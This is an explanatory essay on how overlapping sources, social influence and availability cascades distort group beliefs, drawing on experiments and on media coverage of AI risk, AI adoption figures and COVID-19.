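The true number in this task was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to come closer. In another task the true number was 10,000 and computer A's estimate was far too low, at 2,543. The median guess was 7,232 with independent estimates and 6,200 with blended ones. Double-counting moves people's beliefs too far towards the shared source, so their errors are not consistently too high or too low. Because the shared source is sometimes right, a person who counts a report five times will sometimes appear to have judged well, which makes the habit hard to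 unlearn.

Most participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment either almost fully corrected for the overlap or almost entirely ignored it, so the average describes few of them. On a scale from 0 for full correction to 1 for none, the median score was 0.68 with blended messages and 0.05 with independent ones. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks, but the median was still 0.65.

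Simplifying the task helped far more. With only two computers and one blended message, the median fell to zero. It rose again when participants saw three blended messages built from the same two computers' estimates, although the arithmetic was no harder. In a further version, the same people worked with both the independent and the blended messages, which drew their attention to the difference, and the vast majority then gave the right answer. Most people can therefore do the calculation but do not notice that it is needed.

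Readers of news about AI face a harder problem than these participants, because nobody gives them a diagram showing who got their information from whom. Someone who saw METR's estimate of a doubled pace in three different articles could easily mistake it for three findings. But readers outside the laboratory can ask where a number came from, and the experiment suggests that asking would mostly solve the problem.

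### Seeing other people's estimates

A crowd's average guess is often better than most of its members' guesses, because individual errors partly cancel out. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when members can see one another's answers. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders recorded in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question.

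When students could see others' answers, the spread of guesses narrowed sharply, but the group's combined estimate hardly became more accurate. These students also became more confident than those who saw no other answers. The truth lay closer to the edge of their range of guesses, so a central set of guesses had to include, on average, one more guess on each side to contain it.

The paper's title overstates this result, as a formula from Lorenz and colleagues shows. The squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their average, 8, has a squared error of 4, which is their average individual squared error of 20 minus a variance of 16. After seeing each other's answers, they move to 7 and 9. The average is still 8 and its squared error is still 4, but the average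 individual squared error has fallen from 20 to 5.

If the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the typical member must have become more accurate, so talking helped the students. But it could mislead an official who consults them afterwards, sees only 7 and 9, and concludes that the answer must lie between them. The original guesses of 4 and 12 would have suggested a suitably wide range.

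Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) disputed the claim that social influence does not improve a group's estimate. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked alone, while others joined networks of 40, saw the average answer of the people they were linked to, and then revised their own answers twice. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of links, while in centralised ones one member, chosen at random, had many more than the rest.

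In the decentralised networks, the spread fell by 43%, as it had in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. The median's error fell by 12% and the typical individual's by 23%. People who worked alone and revised their answers made only small individual gains, and their group estimates did not improve. The networks improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less. In DeGroot's terms, they gave more weight to themselves and so had more influence on the others.

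The centralised networks did not reliably make the group more accurate. When the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. This is the Ines example with real people. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

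Becker, Brackbill and Centola attributed the Zurich result to its sample, which they calculated was too small to detect a gain of this size. But Becker found no such gain in a separate experiment on financial forecasts, where decentralised groups converged on the average of their first answers. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets covering 4,002 people and concluded that the shape of the network does not by itself determine whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued, from a mathematical model, that the benefit depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. If a group's average is already right, influence can only leave it unchanged or make it worse.

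There is also some evidence from professional judgment. The Network Dynamics Group, to which Centola belongs, ran 84 group trials in which 2,941 US clinicians worked on diagnosis and treatment questions, and reported that structured information sharing reduced medical errors.

Someone who has carefully counted the sweets in a jar has good reason to ignore a neighbour's guess. A forecaster who refuses to change their AGI timeline may know more than the others or may just be stubborn, and the group will give them the same extra influence either way.

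### When people also want to agree

People can overweight a public source even if they understand where it came from. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right but also to stay close to what others say. Each person has private evidence and sees a public signal that everyone knows the others have seen. The public signal is therefore useful both as evidence about the truth and as the best clue to what others will say.

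In their model, each person chooses

a = (1 − r) × (best estimate of the truth) + r × (best estimate of the average choice)

where r, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about agreeing. Let α be the precision of the public signal, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error, and β the precision of each person's private evidence. The weight that each person ends up placing on the public signal is

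α / (α + β(1 − r))

Suppose a public report puts the arrival of AGI in 2028, a forecaster's own analysis puts it in 2034, and the two are equally precise. With r = 0, the forecaster weights them equally and publishes 2031. With r = 0.5, the forecaster gives the report two-thirds of the weight and publishes 2030, but still believes 2031. Part of the extra agreement therefore comes from people publishing dates that differ from what they believe.

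A modest wish to agree greatly reduces the effective number of opinions. If 100 forecasters all behave this way, the correlation between the errors in their published dates rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the group's forecasts are worth only 1.25 independent opinions instead of 1.98. Private evidence also becomes less useful to each forecaster, so they have less reason to gather it. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found in a broader class of models that a motive to match others makes people's choices more sensitive to public information and the total of those choices more volatile.

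Morris and Shin drew a further conclusion that caused more argument. Because people overreact to the public signal, making it more precise can sometimes make their choices less accurate. Svensson (2005), in *The Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this happens only in very special circumstances. Morris and Shin's own formula supports him. Extra public precision does harm only if

β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

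and r is above 0.5. The right-hand side is smallest when r is 0.75, where it equals 8. So a slightly better public report can do harm only if each person's private evidence is more than eight times as precise as the report. Svensson also showed that when public and private evidence are equally precise, people do better with the public signal than without it. Few outsiders have private evidence about progress inside AI companies that is anywhere near as good as METR's, let alone eight times better, so this model gives little reason to withhold such reports.

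Svensson's defence concerns how close each individual comes to the truth. An official who averages many forecasts cares about the accuracy of the average, where private errors cancel out but the shared public error does not. Morris and Shin calculate how that official would want forecasters to weigh their evidence. With 100 forecasters, and public and private evidence of equal precision, each should put 99% of the weight on their own evidence and 1% on the public evidence. A forecaster who only wants to be right would put 50% on each. Both weightings are reasonable for their purposes, but the official needs independent impressions, which forecasters trying to be right have no reason to publish unless somebody asks for them.

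### Ask first, discuss afterwards

In the Delphi method, participants first answer a questionnaire privately, before they know what anyone else thinks. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, which may include statistics, individual estimates or the arguments behind them, and participants answer again. After one or more further rounds, the organiser takes the mean or median of the final answers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites research by Rowe, Wright and McColl, who found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made answers more accurate than no feedback.

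Anonymity makes it easier to disagree and keeps a famous participant from becoming the centre of the network. Feedback helps individuals improve their estimates, as it did for the students in Zurich. Lorenz and colleagues found that discussion narrows the spread of answers, so the private first round records the answers before that happens. If the organiser publishes the first and last answers, readers can see how uncertain the group was and how far discussion moved it. Nobody can recover this information from a meeting that opens with its best-known expert's forecast.

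The Delphi method cannot make participants' answers independent if they all read the same report the week before. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking participants to name the main source behind their first answer, then averaging the answers by source. Suppose that 90 of 100 participants relied on one report and 10 on another, the reports are equally good and unrelated, and the errors of any two people who used the same report have a correlation of 0.5. A simple average of all 100 answers is then about as accurate as the average of 2.4 independent opinions. Averaging within each group first, and then averaging the two results, raises that number to about 3.8.

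## How outlets and commentators spread an alarm or a reassurance

Asking people to name the main source behind an opinion works only if they know it, and readers of AI news often do not. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* about a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers. They wrote that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. People were soon repeating the shorter claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of AI killing everyone.

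### What a claim gains and loses as it travels

The people who first publish a finding usually publish its limits too, but others may leave them out when they repeat it. Harari and his co-authors wrote in a newspaper that 50% of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk from AI. Their reputations and the newspaper's made the figure more credible, but they left out the number of answers, so readers would naturally assume that all 700 researchers had replied. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim back to the survey and found that the question behind it had a response rate of 4%. On another question, which more people answered, twice as many researchers expected a good outcome as a bad one.

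Retellings can pass for separate confirmations, and they may also persuade by repetition alone. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite experiments in which people found a statement more valid simply because they had heard it before. They conclude that one person repeating a claim can have the same effect as a second person endorsing it.

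When officials respond to a claim, they add to its authority and give reporters a new reason to cover it. On 29 March 2023, *TIME* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for two decades. The next day, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about it and quoted its starkest line, that "literally everyone on Earth will die", but neither of them discussed Yudkowsky's argument for that conclusion.

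A claim that loses its details can still be right. The 4% figure does not mean that everyone else refused to answer, because surveys of this kind often put a question to only some of the participants. In Grace and colleagues' larger survey in autumn 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The claim about "half of AI researchers" therefore had better support some months after it spread than when it began to spread.

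### Availability cascades

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this habit combines with social influence to produce an availability cascade, in which a belief gains acceptance because repetition makes it seem plausible and makes doubt risky to voice.

The informational half works like the cascades among Asha, Bruno and Clara. In the reputational half, people say what will win approval, whether or not they believe it. Kuran and Sunstein use roughly this example to show how the two halves reinforce each other. Two neighbours say that a waste dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth hears all three sound alarmed and becomes sincerely alarmed herself, although she would have felt safe if she had known about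 the third neighbour's doubts.

This makes it harder to detect social pressure by comparing public statements with anonymous answers. The fourth neighbour would give the same answer in a secret ballot as in public, because someone else's pretence has changed what she believes. As some doubters fall silent, the remaining doubters also find fewer people and articles that share their view, and may start to wonder what they have missed.

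Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press reported residents' fears. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but judged them no threat. That June a resident, Lois Gibbs, read the local coverage and began going door to door. By August the state's health commissioner and President Carter had both declared emergencies.

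Scientists who re-examined the evidence within days of Carter's declaration thought officials were overstating the danger, but their view did not calm anyone. In 1980 someone leaked a study to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. It reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and *The New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel appointed by the state's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its conclusions had no appreciable influence. Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and water.

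Kuran and Sunstein call people who set off such a cascade on purpose availability entrepreneurs. Gibbs, for example, once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein think most availability entrepreneurs more or less believe what they say. Companies also set off cascades on purpose, for example by publicising unusually large damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

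News outlets help spread alarms because most of them want a bigger audience, and danger attracts one. Kuran and Sunstein add that the range of opinion in the press can be narrower than it looks, since editors choose commentators whose views cluster around their own. During the Love Canal episode, even the moderate commentators favoured a massive clean-up, and the argument was mostly about details.

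True warnings spread in the same way, as Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge. If global warming is serious but people who say so are treated as fanatics, many who privately agree will keep quiet until a campaigner makes the subject respectable. The process can also hide a real danger if the first influential voices are dismissive and others are afraid to contradict them. In *Availability Cascades*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies and writes as pmarca, also concludes from their theory that the size or absence of a cascade is no guide to whether its subject matters.

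Calling a wave of concern an availability cascade describes how it spread, not whether it is justified. It is more telling that people at Love Canal stayed alarmed despite contrary evidence. Kuran and Sunstein chose their main examples because they thought the public had overreacted, so those cases cannot show how often cascades mislead people.

### What the news reports about AI

An availability cascade needs examples, and most people get them from the news. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the harms that each article reported and sort them into seven types.

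Emphasis varied between countries. Social, economic and environmental harms, such as inequality, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share of articles that mentioned deliberate misuse of AI, including cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia.

The researchers then compared 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political leaning. Right-wing outlets covered misuse more often than left-wing outlets (43.1% of articles against 36.2%), and also discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). They covered social, economic and environmental harms less often (25.7% against 36.7%), but centre-right outlets covered those harms the most, at 40.2%, so this coverage did not decline steadily from left to right.

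Outlets could also report opposite stories within the same category. Under misuse, right-wing outlets reported that the government might push AI to be "woke", while left-wing outlets reported that AI could help far-right conspiracy theorists. Two readers could both become more worried about AI misuse in the same month, each fearing misuse by the other's side. A poll that asked only about "misuse" would record this as a shared shift.

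A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 articles across 27 countries. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, which includes human extinction and loss of control over AI, and 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles that reported harms, and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because GPT-4o, which classified the articles, put about 15% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category.

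Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in all six world regions. That ranking could come from separate newsrooms responding to the same events or from newsrooms reprinting the same agency stories. Both samples omit most paywalled articles and end before the two most recent cases below.

In *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied when people ask for evidence in online discussions. They looked at two Reddit forums in January and early February 2026, one about Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages to one another, and the other about an agent program called OpenClaw. They searched the comments for signs of checking, such as a request for a source or a link to one.

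In the Moltbook forum, popular threads were about twice as likely as others to show signs of checking (33.0% against 16.1%), but the checking started later. Among threads with any checking, the first sign came after a median of 4.21 hours in popular threads and 0.34 hours in the others. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a post can become widely seen before anyone verifies it, which can let an early story become established. Their abstract goes further, describing checking in popular threads as "delayed or entirely absent", although it was absent less often there than in other threads. The share of all threads checked by a given time depends on both how often checking happened and how soon it began.

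| Time since the post | Popular threads (112) | Other threads (336) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

Popular threads were slightly less likely than quiet ones to have been checked within the first hour, but much more likely by the end of the day. Part of the difference in median time to a check probably arises because quiet threads die quickly, which rules out late checks. The bar for "popular" was also low, since a score of six put a Moltbook thread in the top quarter. The study did not measure what readers believed, so the idea that early stories fix their beliefs remains a conjecture. It may be more worrying that the search found no sign of checking in two-thirds of even the popular Moltbook threads.

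### The warnings of March to May 2023

Four warnings about advanced AI appeared within ten weeks in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. On 29 March *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

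On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had left Google. He left to speak freely about AI's risks (Fortune, 2026). Hinton told the newspaper that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

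The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both the letter and the statement, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, given money to Yudkowsky's research institute, and invested in Anthropic. Many of the people involved had been reading and funding one another for years, so someone who heard about all four might have mistaken them for independent judgments.

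However, they were not all repeating one view. Yudkowsky publicly disagreed with the letter, and Hinton had not signed it. The company heads who signed the May statement had not signed the request to pause. The statement attracted them partly because it gave no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed on all three could sign it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also influenced all four warnings, and Hinton had watched their arrival from inside Google. The warnings are therefore stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than four independent ones.

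The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) later wrote, in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, that more than 30,000 experts had signed the letter. The institute had let anybody sign online and had to remove false names, so calling the signatories "experts" made an open petition look like a professional judgment.

According to the centre, people then started using AI for work, school and children's parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. Researchers' estimates barely moved. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, both in the 2022 survey, before any of the four warnings, and in autumn 2023. The warnings seem to have changed how openly researchers discussed the risk more than how large they thought it was.

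### The report that 95% of AI pilots fail

Reassurance can spread in the same way. In July 2025 Challapally, Pease and two colleagues working on Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab initiative that develops ways for AI agents to communicate, released *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how companies use generative AI. They labelled their findings preliminary. They had reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

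The report reassured people who feared that AI would take their jobs or do something worse, but it alarmed people who owned technology shares. A technology that most companies cannot profit from seems unlikely to transform the world soon.

On 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI launched GPT-5, *Fortune* reported in the headline of *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies "are failing". The next day, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were seeing no business return. Nine days later, THE Journal ran nearly the same text as *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025). The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, then used the figure in a *New York Times* article, quoted in the newsletter Understanding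 AI, but applied it to companies that had run AI pilots.

These three claims differ in whether they count pilots, all organisations, or only organisations that ran a pilot. The podcast host Rob Wiblin found in the report that 80% of the surveyed companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of every 100 companies, about 20 had run a pilot and about 5 had succeeded, so the success rate among companies that tried was about a quarter. That was within six months and by what Wiblin considers an extremely demanding standard. Marcus's version was the furthest from the data because it applied the 95% to companies that had run a pilot, whose failure rate was about 75%.

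The sample was also small. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three companies. Press accounts gave larger numbers (150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees) that do not match the report's notes.

Retellings also left out half of the findings. Workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, as Fortune (2025) reported in a separate story, although only 40% of the companies had paid for official subscriptions. This suggests that employees found the technology useful before their employers worked out how to buy it.

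Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, reported that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other companies tied to AI fell significantly in the week of the first stories about the report. Kahn noted that earlier surveys with similar results had not moved prices, such as one in 2023 in which the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. In the week of the fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that there was a bubble in privately held AI start-ups. Kahn thought that investors were already looking for reasons to sell, so the report may have triggered the fall without being its underlying cause.

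NANDA had an interest in the report's conclusion. The report blamed the failures mainly on tools that did not fit into companies' work, and NANDA was developing the kind of agent technology that it might recommend instead. Kahn saw no sign that this had skewed the results. In the same month, Raynovich (2025) complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the report was hard to obtain, which meant that most people who repeated the number could not easily have checked it. Marcus's article appeared after that criticism, so the claim was still spreading despite it.

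A writer who corrects one figure can still misreport another. Kahn, who read the MIT report more carefully than most, wrote that S&P Global had found companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. In S&P Global's own summary (2025), 42% is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects before production. The summary also gives a more balanced picture of returns, with 46% of companies reporting no strong positive effect on any business objective and 19% reporting one on most objectives. Plenty of companies were getting little from AI in 2025, but the evidence for the 95% figure was poor.

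### The essays of February 2026

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening", which compared the moment with February 2020, when few people outside Asia had grasped what COVID-19 would do. The same month, Weeks went through the essay point by point in *Fact checking AI claims*, accepting that the growth in AI's abilities was real and measurable, and that people who had tried only free versions were judging by tools more than a year out of date. But Weeks objected that a pandemic forced the whole world to respond within a few weeks, while organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that Shumer's account of AI doing his whole working day came from an AI executive with six years in the field.

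Shumer's evidence was about how fast AI was improving, and Weeks's main objection was about how fast people would adopt it, so both could be right. Shumer's essay included some private evidence from his own use of the tools. Readers who copied his conclusion were relying on one unusually well-placed user.

The other piece, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by the investment research firm Citrini Research, described how rapid AI progress might damage the economy. It had millions of views and coincided with market movements, according to *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, a post on LessWrong. The timing alone does not show that the piece caused those movements. If the scenario itself moved prices, companies it named should have fallen further than similar companies it left out.

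That post suggests why such writing spreads. The episodes that go viral, including the Moltbook agents that seemed to found religions, show the best or strangest that current systems can do under favourable conditions, while everyday users see something more ordinary. The post cites a Microsoft estimate that only 16.3% of the world's population used generative AI in 2025, which left most people with no experience of their own to check what they read against. Kuran and Sunstein identify this lack of reliable personal information as the key condition for a mistaken informational cascade. Some people who had used AI had outdated experience of it, which encouraged complacency.

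A warning's reach is a poor measure of how much new evidence it contains. Also in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril", and his post got about a million views in two days. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million. *Fortune* estimated that a nearly identical post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days.

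### The charge that the alarm is manufactured

Some critics think the people behind these warnings are manipulative availability entrepreneurs. One accusation is that AI companies talk up the danger because it makes their products sound powerful and because strict rules would burden smaller rivals most. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Another accusation is that a few wealthy donors paid for the organisations that produce the warnings, so an apparent consensus is one set of opinions repeated by many groups.

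Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the same month he set up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, and his foundation had been among the main donors to the institute that published the letter. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million and had also supported AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 survey.

Sacks was answering *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described advanced AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and wrote that he had come to this view reluctantly. The essay is weak evidence against the charge, because someone stirring up fear for profit would also claim to be sincere. Actions that require the speaker to give something up are better evidence. Hinton gave up a position at Google and gained no market advantage by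 it, and Bengio and Russell are academics.

Donors also tend to fund people who already agree with them. A grant to a group that is already worried pays for staff, press officers and open letters, which draw attention to the group's belief but don't create it. The survey results fit this account better than the idea that funding created the concern. If the 2023 campaign had created researchers' concern, their median estimate should have risen afterward, but it did not. Open Philanthropy's support for the survey team could have influenced which questions the team asked, but it is harder to see how it could have influenced hundreds of researchers' anonymous answers.

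People can question the motives behind reassurance as well as alarm. NANDA stood to gain if companies lost faith in existing tools, and Andreessen, who warns readers about availability cascades, profits when investors and legislators are relaxed about AI. But a reader who discounted everyone with a stake would have few people left to listen to on either side. A more useful test is whether others can check a claim without relying on the speaker. Anyone who obtained the MIT report could recalculate its percentages, as Wiblin did, but nobody outside Anthropic could test Clark's account of what the company was building that way.

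## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed about sources and beliefs

In early 2020 most people had to rely on others to tell them how dangerous the new coronavirus was, as most people now do with advanced AI. The records from the pandemic are much better, so researchers could compare what people heard on a given day with what they did over the following weeks and how many of them died.

### Two hosts on one channel

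*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compares Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, whose evening programmes ran back to back on Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, and each drew about four million viewers a day. In transcripts from 2019, the two programmes covered much the same topics in much the same way. They diverged in January 2020. Carlson devoted much of his 28 January programme to the virus and kept warning about it throughout February. Hannity barely mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against the president. By mid-March, after President Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was also treating the virus as a serious threat.

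On 3 April the researchers surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they had first changed their behaviour, for example by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers had done so four or five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three or four days earlier. But people who did not want to worry about the virus may have already preferred Hannity.

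To deal with this, the researchers needed differences in viewing that were unrelated to opinions about the virus. Someone who turns on the television during Hannity's slot is more likely to end up watching him in a place where Fox is popular. For each area, they therefore multiplied the share of homes watching other channels during his slot by Fox's audience share outside the two hosts' hours. They used the product to predict how far the local audience leaned towards Hannity, while holding the two shares themselves constant. This removes the effect of simply liking Fox or watching television late.

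Areas whose predicted audience leaned more towards Hannity by one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) had 26% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. A direct comparison of areas, adjusted for age, income, health and politics, gave only 4% more for 28 March. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the smaller estimates as a lower bound. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. The method assumes that the product affects deaths only through the audiences of these two programmes. Nobody can prove this, although the product was unrelated to how an area had voted in 2016.

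The timing suggests that the two hosts' coverage caused the differences between their audiences. The hosts' coverage differed most in mid-February, and their viewers' behaviour differed most about two weeks later. The effect on cases followed about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths about two weeks later still. All of these differences then shrank. A lasting difference between the audiences, such as in trust in science, would not have risen and fallen in this sequence. If viewers relied on a shared source, we would expect this pattern, including the recovery after the source changed its message.

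Viewers seem to have trusted opinion programmes for facts, not only for entertainment. In a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,000 regular viewers of Fox or its left-leaning rival MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a past date. Before guessing, participants could choose one clip to watch from two news programmes and two opinion programmes. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, although the news programmes were more likely to mention the statistic. Raising the prize for a good guess from $10 to $100 did not change these choices.

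### Channel numbers as an accident

A second natural experiment uses the channel numbers that cable companies assign. Viewers watch a channel less the higher its number, and Fox's number varies from place to place for largely historical reasons. Households where Fox has a low number therefore watch more of it by accident, so their behaviour can show the effect of the extra viewing. ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020) describes how researchers used this variation across more than 2,000 cable systems.

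*The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (Simonov, Sacher and colleagues, 2022) combined this design with location data from about eight million mobile phones. A 10% increase in Fox viewing in a zip code reduced stay-at-home compliance by 0.76 percentage points. Results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive but suggested a smaller increase in compliance.

Channel numbers change little over time, so a household that watched more Fox in 2020 had probably watched more of it for years. The estimate may therefore include the effect of long exposure to the channel's politics as well as the effect of what its hosts said about the virus. Comparing Hannity with Carlson largely avoids this problem because both audiences watched Fox.

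The two designs give more consistent results for behaviour than for deaths. Bursztyn and colleagues cite two other teams that used channel numbers. One found that Fox viewing raised death rates, while the other's estimate was positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a survey of Republicans, the second team also found that Hannity's viewers began distancing later than others and Carlson's earlier.

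### February and March 2020

For much of February 2020, politicians and news outlets of all political leanings suggested that the United States would probably contain the virus, and so did Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist. Tucker Carlson disagreed with most experts that month and was right. But that did not make him a reliable source on the virus's origin. He later hosted a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created it as a weapon.

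| Date in 2020 | Events | Attention and behaviour in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | Carlson is already warning his viewers |
| Mid-February | Many officials still expect containment | The virus takes up 10–15% of airtime on cable news |
| About 1 March | The first recorded US deaths | Carlson's viewers are 11.7 points more likely than other Fox viewers to have changed their behaviour, and Hannity's 11.2 points less likely |
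| 10 March | 959 recorded US cases and 28 deaths | A national survey on the virus begins |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | Perceived risk rises day by day |
| 16 March | 4,632 recorded US cases and 85 deaths; President Trump advises against gatherings of more than ten people | The virus takes up about 70% of airtime |

Two documents from that fortnight became famous. On 10 March Tomas Pueyo, a technology executive with no training in epidemiology, published an essay called "Coronavirus: Why You Must Act Now". It used figures from China and Italy to argue that true infections far outnumbered recorded cases, and was viewed tens of millions of times within about ten days. On 16 March Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London released Report 9, which estimated that an epidemic without any response would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the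 United States. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, describe Report 9 as one of the studies politicians cited most widely. They also note its warning of "very large uncertainties" about how the virus spread and how well each measure would work.

Report 9 cannot explain the school closures that Italy began on 5 March or those that Denmark, Ireland and France had announced by 12 March, because it came out later. Its influence is more plausible in Britain, where the prime minister asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on the day it appeared and ordered a lockdown a week later, although the government's advisers had already seen much of the modelling. The Imperial team said it had strengthened its recommendation partly because of new information from Italian and British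 hospitals about how many patients would need intensive care. The report was a shared source that contained new evidence, so its influence does not mean that officials were merely copying.

Surveys recorded how quickly the public's beliefs changed. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 and 16 March. The 375 people surveyed twice, about five days apart, thought they were more likely to catch the virus the second time. Because the same people answered both times, the increase can't be explained only by a change in who responded. These respondents still rated their own risk below that of the average person in their neighbourhood, state or country.

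Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,414 Americans between 10 and 16 March for *Know your epidemic, know your response* (2020). On average, respondents put their chance of infection within three months at 20%, and this estimate rose by 3.8 percentage points each time national cases doubled. Recorded cases rose almost fivefold over those six days, which implies an increase of about nine points.

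But everyone surveyed on the same day faced the same national count, so this result cannot separate the count's effect from the effect of other news. When Ciancio and colleagues compared states on the same day, people in states with more cases did not give clearly higher estimates of their own risk. The average estimate was 21% in California, New York and Washington, where the virus was already spreading widely, and 20% elsewhere. That week, Americans' beliefs about infection seem to have followed national news more closely than local danger. Local conditions did affect behavior, since people in states with more cases were more likely to be avoiding others.

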